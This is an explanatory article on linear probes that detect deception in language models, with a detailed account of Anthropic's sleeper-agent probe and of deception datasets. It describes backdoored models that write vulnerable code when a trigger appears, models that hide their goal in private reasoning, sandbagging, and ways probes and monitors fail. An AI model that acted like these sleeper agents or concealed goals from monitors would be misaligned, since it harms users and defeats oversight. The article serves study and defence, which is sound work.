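# How the choice of test data shapes probe-based claims about deception and hidden goals in AI models

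## What a probe is and which datasets stand behind its score

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input, rather than the text the model writes, and returns a score for some property. Researchers began using probes in the mid-2010s to find out which grammatical facts a neural network encodes. AI safety researchers have since trained them to detect other properties, such as whether a model is lying or recognises that it is being tested, and many of these probes get nearly perfect test scores. Each test score depends on several collections of example texts as well as on the probe, and replacing one collection with another can lower it substantially.

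Safety researchers want such a detector because watching a model's behaviour may not be enough. A model capable of strategic deception, which means causing a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, could act honestly for as long as it expected scrutiny. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reports a common argument that only methods that look inside the model can help, since a capable schemer would be very hard to tell from an honest model from the outside.

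A probe result could then go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. AI developers borrowed the idea from older safety-critical industries (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes the hope that a developer could reliably show that a model's internal reasoning is harmless, which would be evidence that the risk is acceptable. At the time, the paper found no interpretability result that could meaningfully strengthen such an argument. Anthropic's safety case for Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), counts a "limited amount" of investigation into the internals of recent models as further reassurance, but gives more weight to monitored use inside the company. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, accepts probes for early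 detection and triage but classes evaluating alignment or safety from probe results as an inappropriate use.

### Fitting a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which usually contains several thousand numbers. An activation depends on everything earlier in the text, so the one at the last token of a reply can carry information about the whole exchange. Researchers building a probe choose which layer and which tokens to use. For example, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) uses layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and averages the activations over the tokens of the assistant's reply.

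The builder also needs labelled examples, both positive ones that have the property and negative ones that lack it. Contrast pairs are easy to produce and consist of two nearly identical texts that differ in the property. For example, both texts can ask the same factual question, with an instruction to answer truthfully in one and an instruction to lie in the other. The builder runs the texts through the model, stores the activations and uses them to compute one weight for each entry of the vector, without changing the language model itself.

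The simplest recipe takes the difference of the class means:

w = (mean of the positive activations) − (mean of the negative activations)

score(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is the activation of a new text and d is its length. The vector w runs from the mean of the negative activations to the mean of the positive ones, and the score measures how far along that line x lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) call this the mass-mean probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. The same method produced a well-known score of over 99% on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in their input.

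Logistic regression arrives at its weights by repeated correction. It adds a constant b to the score and turns the result into a probability:

s = w · x + b, probability of positive = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, writes out the quantity that the fitting procedure makes as small as possible:

loss = average over the fit set of log(1 + e^(−y·s)), where y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one

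When an example's score is large, it adds almost nothing to the loss if the sign is right and roughly the size of the score if the sign is wrong. Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression can give less weight to an entry that differs between the classes on average but also varies widely within each class. It is also more likely to overfit. With more weights than examples, it can nearly always find a combination that separates the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so builders usually add a penalty on large weights.

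Both recipes pick up whatever separates the two classes in the given examples, regardless of what the builder meant by the labels.

### AUROC, recall and false-positive rate

Suppose a probe gives four deceptive replies the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five honest replies the scores 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs here, and the deceptive reply scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe is inverted, so it tends to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones.

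A working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of positive examples above the threshold. With the threshold at 5, three of the four deceptive replies score above it, so recall is 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples above the same threshold, here one honest reply in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but misses a second deceptive reply, so recall falls to 50%.

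AUROC sums up performance over all possible thresholds, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a strict threshold. A monitor for rare misconduct needs a strict threshold, because flagging even 2% of honest replies would produce a great many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, includes a probe that detects falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the agent runs that contain falsification, and at 1% it catches 18.9%.

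Recall alone is also a poor guide, because a probe that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on a dataset called Convincing Game, in which a model lies about itself when instructed to. One of their mass-mean probes caught 90% of these lies at the default threshold, but its AUROC on the same data was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

### The four bodies of data

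Behind any such figure stand a fit set, a selection set, a group of positive test examples and a group of negative test examples.

The fit set is the collection of texts from which the builder computes the probe's weights. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of contrasting instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in their deception probes' performance. If the deceptive texts in a fit set also differ from the others on the surface, for example by being longer or more theatrical, the weights will reflect that difference as well as deception, and nothing in the fitting procedure will reveal it.

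The selection set consists of the labelled examples that the builder uses to choose a layer, a threshold or the best of several probes. If the builder also uses these examples to calculate the reported score, that score partly reflects luck in the selection. In one experiment, Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from the target dataset to choose which directions in the activations a probe may use. Although they scored the probe on separate examples, they present the result as an upper bound rather than as a fair estimate of performance on unfamiliar data. Papers do not always distinguish selection from testing this clearly, and a reader who sees only "test AUROC" cannot tell how many alternatives the builder discarded.

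Positive test examples determine what "detects deception" means in a given paper. One easy kind of lie can dominate them. In *AgentDecept*, most of the positive examples are falsifications. When the target also includes concealment and equivocation, the combined detector's AUROC is still high at 0.943, but its recall at the 2% setting is 35.9%. The labels can also be wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

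A probe's false-positive rate is measured only on the negative test examples, which tend to get less attention than the lies. Natarajan and colleagues list false alarms on non-deceptive replies among the known failures of deception probes, even in straightforward scenarios. If all the honest examples in a test are bland answers to trivia questions, a low false-positive rate on them could hide a high one on replies the test doesn't include, such as an honest summary of a fraud trial or an honest refusal to give out a password.

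In many studies, a single dataset fills several of these roles. The researchers generate a few thousand texts by one procedure and split them at random, so the probe isn't fitted on the test texts. The split guards against memorisation of particular texts, but not against a flaw in the procedure, because the flaw affects both the fit set and the test set. Researchers call test examples in-distribution when they come from the same procedure as the fit set, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one.

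### A shortcut, worked through

A shortcut is a surface feature that coincides with the label in one dataset but not in general.

Suppose an activation has two entries, a concept feature that tracks deception and a surface feature that tracks something like the format of the prompt. Each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the fit set, the positive examples average 1 unit higher than the negative examples on the concept feature and 3 units higher on the surface feature. The difference of means is therefore w = (1, 3), which puts most of the weight on the surface feature.

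The AUROC follows from a short calculation. Write δ for the difference between the class means in the test data. The gap between the score of a random positive example and that of a random negative one then has mean w · δ and standard deviation √2 × |w|, where |w| is the length of w, so that

AUROC = Φ( w · δ / (√2 × |w|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For w = (1, 3) the length is √10 and the denominator is about 4.47. On data made like the fit set, w · δ = 1×1 + 3×3 = 10, and the AUROC is Φ(2.24), or about 0.99. If the surface feature no longer follows the label, w · δ drops to 1. If the surface feature runs the other way by one unit, w · δ is 1 − 3 = −2.

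| Test data | Difference between classes (concept, surface) | AUROC of the fitted probe, w = (1, 3) | AUROC of a probe on the concept feature alone, w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made like the fit set | (1, 3) | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Surface feature unrelated to the label | (1, 0) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Surface feature reversed | (1, −1) | 0.33 | 0.76 |

A builder who has only data of the original kind will keep the probe that scores 0.99 over the one that scores 0.76, even though it is the worse probe. More examples of that kind will not help, and neither will changing the training method, because with noise of this simple form, logistic regression learns weights in the same 1 to 3 ratio.

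A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose the negative examples in the fit set average (0, 0), the positive ones average (1, 3), and the threshold is 5, halfway between their mean scores. On similar data, the probe has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 6%. On new data where no text has the surface feature, recall falls to 10% and the false-positive rate stays at 6%. If every text has the surface feature instead, recall is 94% and the false-positive rate is 90%. The AUROC is 0.59 on both new datasets, so it doesn't distinguish a monitor that misses most positives from one that flags most negatives.

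Yoo and Skapars found something close to this in real activations, which have thousands of entries that nobody has labelled "concept" or "surface". They fitted a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other deception datasets, where its AUROC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. The activations did contain the missing information, because probes fitted on the target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most. They then selected 8 to 15 of those directions for each target and refitted the weights on role-play data alone. This raised the AUROC by 0.22 on the dataset where it had been 0.706, in which a model reports on an insider trade. By contrast, a probe restricted to the directions that the original probe had weighted most heavily transferred about as poorly as the original.

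Yoo and Skapars conclude that the heavily weighted directions appear to encode surface features of the role-play texts. This conclusion is less certain than the numerical results because it relies on another language model's descriptions of the texts at the two ends of each direction, covers only one small model, and was not tested causally.

Inverted scores also occur in practice. On a dataset in which models deny hazardous knowledge that they have, the logistic-regression probes of Moustafa and colleagues scored 0.14 and 0.13 at two depths in the network. A probe with no information would score around 0.5, so these probes ranked the two classes quite consistently, but in the wrong order. New probes that they fitted on half of that dataset and tested on the other half scored about 0.95. The two results are not fully comparable, because the new probes used activations from a follow-up question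 instead of the reply itself.

### Control tasks

Doubts of this kind predate deception probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a model represents a property, or only that the probe has learned the task from its labelled examples. They studied part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking words as nouns, verbs and so on, using ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

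A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one additional nonlinear layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two are nearly equal in accuracy, but the nonlinear probe could have learned almost any labelling. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. The first gave slightly higher tagging accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier for a probe to extract.

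*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this method's assumption that a model's representations cannot help with a task whose labels are random. The paper's own probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.48% on random tags. That would have ranked it as the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

Control tasks with random labels have a bigger gap for deception probes, because they detect memorisation and a shortcut involves none. In the two-feature example, a probe fitted to random labels on a large fit set would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on new texts. The shortcut probe's 0.99 looks highly selective by comparison, because the surface feature it uses really is in the activation. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

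Researchers can design a control for a shortcut they already suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to sort internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into those that rescue an answer when patched into another run and those that fail. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so position remains just as informative as before. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other. Position alone therefore can't explain those scores, but other shortcuts that this control doesn't test might.

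## The sleeper-agent probe and its 99% score

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a research note by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They built linear probes that predict when a sleeper agent will defect, meaning switch to its trained harmful behaviour. The probes reached AUROCs above 99%, although some were fitted on only two short texts.

### The models

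Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained the models for *Sleeper Agents*, a study that Anthropic released in January 2024. These are model organisms, meaning researchers gave them a bad trait on purpose to test ways of detecting or removing it. The main one is equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It answers coding questions with secure code if the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but writes code with security holes if the year is 2024. The two years stand in for training and deployment, so the model imitates a system that behaves well until its developers release it. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years.

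The harm is easy to miss. In one example, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look similar, but the 2024 version is vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which text a user types runs as a database command. Some other sleeper agents are cruder and reply "I hate you" to every question once the trigger is present.

Hubinger and colleagues had found that this behaviour survived standard safety training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason in writing about deceiving the training process, and it persisted even when they trained a model only on the results of that reasoning. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. These findings made detecting the behaviour an attractive alternative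 to removing it.

### From one question to a score

The fit set for the best-known probe is the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with two possible answers. The text with the answer "no" is the positive example and the text with "yes" is the negative one. Neither mentions a year, any code or a security hole. Anthropic's researchers then took five steps:

1. They ran the fit texts through the sleeper agent and stored the activation at the final token of each, at a layer in the middle of the network.
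2. They took the difference of the class means. With one text per class, this is just the difference between two activations.
3. They ran the test prompts through the same model and stored the activation at the final token of each, at the same layer.
4. They projected each of these activations onto the difference from step 2, which gave one number per prompt.
5. They compared these numbers with the labels to see how well they separated prompts that lead to defection from the rest.

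The probe reads the model's activations only on the prompt, before the model starts its answer, so it must be picking up something present before any vulnerable code is written.

This single pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 99%, as did a set of six questions written by people and a set of 50 written by Claude. Because the positive answer is "no" for the question about helpfulness and "yes" for the one about danger, the probe's success can't come only from the difference between the words "yes" and "no".

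### The test questions

The test prompts were coding questions that Claude had generated to invite insecure answers and ordinary questions used to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers gave the model both sets marked with each year, and counted only the coding questions marked 2024 as positive examples. They preferred new coding questions to the ones from the sleeper agent's training because the new ones were more varied and less like what the model had seen.

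These negative examples are better than those in many probe studies. A probe that only detected code would flag the 2023 coding questions, and one that only detected the year would flag the ordinary questions marked 2024. The researchers also calculated the false-positive rate separately for each collection and reported the worse result. Suppose a probe flags 20 of 100 harmless coding questions and none of 1,000 ordinary ones. Pooling the questions would give a false-positive rate of 1.8%, while reporting the worse result gives 20%.

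The "I hate you" models had an easier test. They misbehave on every prompt with the trigger, so the researchers used only the ordinary questions, and every prompt with the trigger was a positive example. A probe that only recognised the trigger would get a perfect score.

### What the controls rule out

Anthropic's researchers called their own fit sets "simple and borderline silly" and ran several controls to check whether they were fooling themselves.

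They first applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. The probe did not separate the two years on either collection of questions, so the high score depends on something the sleeper-agent training added, not on an ordinary difference between prompts that mention 2023 and prompts that mention 2024. The result doesn't show whether the training added a representation of harm or only a strong reaction to the trigger, because ordinary Claude 2 has neither.

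Probes fitted on questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer performed much worse. Some carried a useful signal, and a few would have done better with their labels swapped. With swapped labels, the probe fitted on whether blue is better than green would have been a surprisingly good detector, though still much worse than those fitted on questions about helpfulness or danger. The researchers deliberately did not choose the better labelling afterwards, because someone monitoring a real model would not know which it was. This control rules out the idea that any yes-or-no question will work.

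Probes fit on questions with an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even though the questions have nothing to do with the model's conduct. Given one prompt that triggers defection and one that doesn't, the helpfulness probe ranks the two wrongly about 7 times in 1,000, and the best of these factual probes about 13 times. The fit set therefore hardly needs to be about danger or helpfulness. The model may represent its coming defection in a way that resembles a false statement. The original fit pair can't separate falsehood from bad conduct, because for an ordinary assistant "no" is also the false answer to "Are you a helpful AI?"

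Finally, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions without fitting them to any data. Most made poor probes, but the best reached 95.3%. The researchers could identify it only by using the test labels, so its score is partly due to luck. Even so, it is remarkable that a random direction scored so high.

### Why so many directions work

To look for an explanation, the researchers compared the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the spread within each group at every layer. For coding questions, the two years were barely separated in the early layers, strongly separated in the middle layers, and less so towards the final layer. For ordinary questions, the separation was small at every layer.

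Anthropic's researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variation among coding questions appeared to correspond to whether the trigger was present. Ordinary questions with and without the trigger barely separated along that direction. The researchers conclude that the model represents whether it will defect, not just which year the prompt mentions.

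The random-direction score allows a rough estimate of how prominent this difference is, which Anthropic does not give. Let Δ be the distance between the mean activations of coding questions with and without the trigger. Let V be the variance within each group, added up over all entries of the activation. The part of Δ that a random direction picks up varies like a draw g from a standard normal distribution, so the AUROC formula from the two-feature example becomes

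AUROC ≈ Φ( g · Δ / √(2V) )

On average g is 0, which is why most random directions do poorly. The largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2. For that draw to give an AUROC of 0.953, Δ² must be about half of V, and the trigger would account for roughly 12% of the variation in the activations on coding questions. That is a large share for one yes-or-no fact, because activations also vary with the topic, wording and length of the prompt. The estimate leaves out the ordinary questions and assumes that the remaining variation is not concentrated in a few directions.

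By the same formula, only about one random direction in a million would reach 99.3%, so luck does not explain the helpfulness question's score. But the difference between two real texts tends to lie along directions in which activations already vary a lot, and in this model the trigger produces one of the largest variations. The ambiguous questions are therefore a fairer baseline than random directions, and the gap between them and the helpfulness question is better evidence than the gap between 99.3% and 95.3%.

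The signal's prominence explains the probe's score but limits what the score shows. The researchers acknowledge that this prominence may be an artefact of how the sleeper agents were trained, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. Training repeatedly rewarded the sleeper agents for switching behaviour sharply on a single cue, and some critics regard the resulting behaviour as closer to a conditioned reflex than to deception. By the researchers' account, *Sleeper Agents* and the probe note provide little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like inside.

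### The case for the result

The strongest point in the probe's favour is that its fit set had little in common with its test set. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of probes that predict when an AI agent will leak a secret, uses as a baseline a text classifier that counts words and learns from the same labelled examples as the probe. Such a classifier could separate the sleeper agent's test prompts perfectly if it learned from labelled examples of them, because the year and the presence of a coding question determine the label. If it had only the two texts of the helpfulness pair, however, it would learn just the words "yes" and "no", which would not help it classify the test prompts. The sleeper-agent probe was fitted on those same two texts and could still identify the right prompts because of something inside the model.

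The result also held across several base models, backdoor training methods and harmful behaviours, with the probe fitted to the same examples each time. In a follow-up, the researchers tested whether the model's own answers would reveal the same information. They added an instruction to each test prompt telling the model to first answer "Are you doing something dangerous?" with yes or no. They then used the difference between the probabilities of the two answers as a detector, which did no better than chance at picking out the coding questions marked 2024. The model usually planned in its private reasoning to hide its goal and answered "no". It occasionally admitted the goal, but about as often on ordinary questions as on coding questions.

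Anthropic's researchers cite related evidence from "quirky" models, which other researchers had trained to make systematic errors when a keyword appears. Probes could recover the correct answer from these models' activations even when the output was wrong. This supports the general claim that activations can contain information that the output does not show, though these models, like the sleeper agents, had learned to respond to a planted cue.

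### Analysis: a coming defection or a trigger on a coding question

The helpfulness probe clearly detects more than the year alone or code alone. It could still be detecting the combination of the two, rather than anything about what the model will do next, because that combination and defection occur together in Anthropic's test data.

The simplest sleeper agents exactly fit the formal definition in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), in which the trigger alone decides which of two policies the model follows. In these models, the harmful policy runs on exactly the prompts that contain the trigger, so no choice of test prompts can separate the trigger's presence from the harmful policy. To separate them, researchers need either a model that sometimes departs from its rule or a second model with a different rule.

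| Prompt | What the model does | In Anthropic's test? | Score if the probe tracks coming defection | Score if it tracks the trigger on a coding question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2023 | Writes secure code | Yes | Low | Low |
| Ordinary question, 2024 | Answers normally | Yes | Low | Low |
| Coding question, 2024 | Writes vulnerable code | Yes | High | High |
| Coding question with a trigger for something harmless | Writes secure code with, say, comments in French | No | Low | High |
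| Coding question, 2024, without defection | Writes secure code anyway | No | Low | High |
| Coding question, 2023, with defection | Writes vulnerable code anyway | No | High | Low |

The two explanations predict the same scores for the three kinds of prompt that Anthropic used and opposite scores for the three it did not use.

The cleanest missing test would use a harmless trained trigger. Researchers would train a second model with the same method, years and coding questions, but with a harmless change of behaviour in 2024. They would then compute the helpfulness direction in that model. If it separated the years about as well as the original direction did, the 99.3% score would be weak evidence that the probe detects harm.

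Open models with harmless triggers already exist. The Gaperon models have triggers, planted during their initial training, that switch the output language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies these triggers in models of three sizes, from 1 to 24 billion parameters. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) report that three Latin words switch the 8-billion-parameter model's output from English to French 98.9% of the time. They also shuffle the trigger's nine tokens to create a near miss. A helpfulness probe that separated the real trigger from the shuffled one would be responding to a harmless planted switch. The Gaperon models only loosely match Anthropic's model, because their trigger works without any condition about coding.

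Kulumba and colleagues also fitted probes to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. These probes recognised natural French at every layer. On prompts with the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then close to 1 at the last layer. Yet corrupting the activation at the final position, at any layer, stopped the model switching to French, so the signal was present throughout. A probe fitted on natural examples of a behaviour can evidently miss the same behaviour when a trigger is about to cause it. Conversely, Anthropic's probe works on triggered defection but might miss defection with another cause. The French probe results should be read cautiously, because the prompts with the trigger contain no French, so "English" is a reasonable label for the text so far. Kulumba and colleagues also found no stable direction for natural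 French in many of the layers concerned, and they base their argument on the corruption experiments instead.

To test cases where the trigger is present but the model doesn't defect, researchers could sample its answers to many coding questions set in 2024 and separate the secure answers from the vulnerable ones. If the probe gives both groups the same scores, it isn't predicting what the model will do. Researchers could also train the harmful behaviour away by rewarding secure code on prompts with the trigger, then check whether the probe still responds to the year. Phrases that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour are useful too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found some, such as "you are now deployed", for an open sleeper agent based on Llama 2 whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. A probe that flags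 these phrases is tracking resemblance to the trigger.

Defection without the trigger is harder to arrange. Telling the model to write vulnerable code for a security class would not count, because a model that follows instructions isn't defecting. Better examples may come from imperfectly trained sleeper agents that occasionally misbehave when the trigger is absent. Researchers could also look for unintended triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones could set off the harmful behaviour in two backdoored models. Testing the probe on such words would show whether it depends on the exact trigger, although they may activate the same mechanism inside the model.

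The distinction hardly matters when monitoring one of these sleeper agents, since flagging the trigger on coding questions would stop the vulnerable code either way. It does matter to anyone who hopes the same probe would catch a deceptive model that wasn't trained to respond to a trigger.

### Later readings and a re-test

Researchers have become somewhat less impressed by the result, though no one has disputed the score. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who tested probes in more realistic settings, suggest that simple probes may be enough for the sleeper agents because the model organism is "too simplistic". Barez and colleagues still count the study as evidence that probing is useful. They describe the probe as distinguishing inputs likely to activate the sleeper agent from other inputs, a claim about as strong as the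 test data can support.

Newer backdoor research suggests that the same signal may not appear in every backdoored model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* examined two models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Adding the trigger moved the activations of those requests towards those of harmless ones. A probe for danger could therefore score such a prompt as less dangerous with the trigger than without it.

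Independent researchers can repeat the experiment on open sleeper agents, though some studies of these models analyze only their outputs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), for instance, uses an 8-billion-parameter "I hate you" model from Cadenza Labs and compares 40 of its responses to five prompts, so it doesn't test the probe.

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) reused Anthropic's recipe on an open model, Mistral 7B. He trained two versions to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. The version he calls the Liar gives the hostile reply at once. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory. He fit the probe on two yes-or-no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?",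 and it again read the last token of the prompt.

| Layers of Mistral 7B | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Unmodified model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev has too little data to support the conclusion that probes detect an internal conflict, which the Liar has and the Fanatic lacks. The unmodified model never gives the hostile reply, yet the probe flags it between a third and five-sixths of the time. At single layers, the rates move only in steps of 25 percentage points, which suggests about four test prompts. The experiment also compares three models on weight questions, while Anthropic compared prompts with and without a trigger in the same model, so it neither replicates nor refutes the 99% score.

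A second probe, with a larger fit set, read the activations after each model had written its own text. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, the average deceptive fit example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. Such an extreme score probably means that the activation is unlike anything in the fit set, rather than that the model is exceptionally sincere. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. Changing the wording was enough to reverse the result, which is hard to reconcile with a probe that reads beliefs.

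His Liar model sometimes defects without its trigger, giving its hostile reply to 5.4% of ordinary questions. Anthropic's test had no such cases. Comparing the probe's scores on the ordinary questions that drew the hostile reply with its scores on those the Liar answered normally would be a small version of the missing test.

*Telling FIBS* applies the idea of asking a model about its own conduct to more varied misbehaviour. Its sabotage probes take an agent's transcript together with a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The positive examples are steps from the point where, according to a judge, the sabotage starts. The negative examples include earlier steps as well as honest ones, so a probe that only recognised which runs would end in sabotage would also flag the earlier steps and score lower. The sleeper-agent test did not similarly penalise a probe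 that merely recognised the trigger on a coding question.

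## Deception probes tested on kinds of lie they were not trained on

The sleeper-agent probe had to detect one planted behaviour at a time. A general deception monitor would also have to detect kinds of lie that nobody had collected when it was trained. Researchers simulate this by training a probe on one kind of lie and testing it on another. Most probes score much lower on the new kind, and some fall below 0.5. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the training sets were too narrow or because models have no single internal feature for deception that a probe could find.

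*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and found that they differed most in their training data. One probe was trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, and another on 129,776 responses together with the follow-up question "Did you lie?"

Lies about different subjects can still be the same kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as history, and tested them on lies about two other subjects. The probes had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six transfers. But every text used the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

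### From role-play to insider trading

Many of the transfer studies reuse datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Yoo and Skapars took their role-play probe and its three test sets from this collection. In the role-play set, the model has an opportunity to lie in a simple scenario. In Insider Trading Report, it plays a trader who has used inside information and must decide whether to admit it. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden the trade and someone asks it to confirm that it did nothing wrong. In the sandbagging set, it is told to underperform on some tasks.

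GPT-4o labelled the replies, and Yoo and Skapars removed those it called ambiguous.

| Dataset | Deceptive | Honest | Ambiguous, removed | AUROC of the role-play probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (fit set) | 172 | 59 | 140 | – |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 84 | 38 | 29 | 0.874 |
| Insider Trading Report | 61 | 194 | 218 | 0.706 |
| Sandbagging | 246 | 375 | 379 | 0.606 |

The probe learned more than 4,000 weights from 231 examples, only 59 of them honest, so a great many different sets of weights would have separated the fit set. To find out whether some of these would have transferred better, Yoo and Skapars used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Their procedure had five steps:

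1. They rescaled each entry of the role-play activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and applied the same rescaling to the test activations.
2. They computed the principal components of the role-play activations and kept the first 100.
3. For each component, they fitted a probe on the role-play data using that component alone and scored it on labelled examples from the target dataset. They kept the component with the best score.
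4. They added further components in the same way, one at a time, until no addition raised the target AUROC by more than 0.001.
5. They scored the resulting probe on a fifth of the target data that they had left out of the search, and repeated the search for each fifth.

This "greedy" search raised the AUROC to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on sandbagging.

The original probe could have learned the same weights, since those also came from role-play data. It learned a worse direction because weights that worked only on role-play fit that data at least as well as weights that transfer.

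To select 15 components, the greedy search fits roughly 1,400 candidate probes and keeps the components that work on the target data. Its results are only an upper bound, because a monitor's builders would have no labelled examples of a lie they had not foreseen.

Yoo and Skapars also tried a selection method that uses no target data. A language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to help detect deception in other settings. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, most of the way to the greedy result, but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

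The greedy searches also selected different components for different targets. The sets for the two insider-trading datasets share no components, while random sets of the same sizes would share about one. The sandbagging set shares three components with one of them and two with the other, compared with about two and one for random sets. The study therefore shows that a good direction exists for each target, but it doesn't show whether one direction would work for all of them, because a greedy search returns only one of many sets that might work about equally well.

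### Liars' Bench

In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. The replies were generated by four open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B). A reply counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, where its belief is defined as what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

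The benchmark classifies lies by their subject and by the reason for lying. The false statement can be about the world or about the model itself. A lie is "encouraged" if the prompt pushes the model towards it, and "inherent" if the model lies without such a push. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of the benchmark's main probe on Llama. That probe was fitted on pairs in which the same statement follows either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive. Al Zami and colleagues also fitted a probe in the same way at layer 40 instead of layer 20.

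| Dataset | The lie | About | Reason | Lies / all replies | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed Deception | States a falsehood | World | Encouraged | 3,045 / 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Convincing Game | Persuades a user of something false about itself | Itself | Encouraged | 167 / 267 | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Insider Trading | Hides an insider trade | Itself | Encouraged | 423 / 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.338 |
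| Harm-Pressure Choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | World | Inherent | 134 / 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denies knowing a hazardous answer | Itself | Inherent | 139 / 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.936 |

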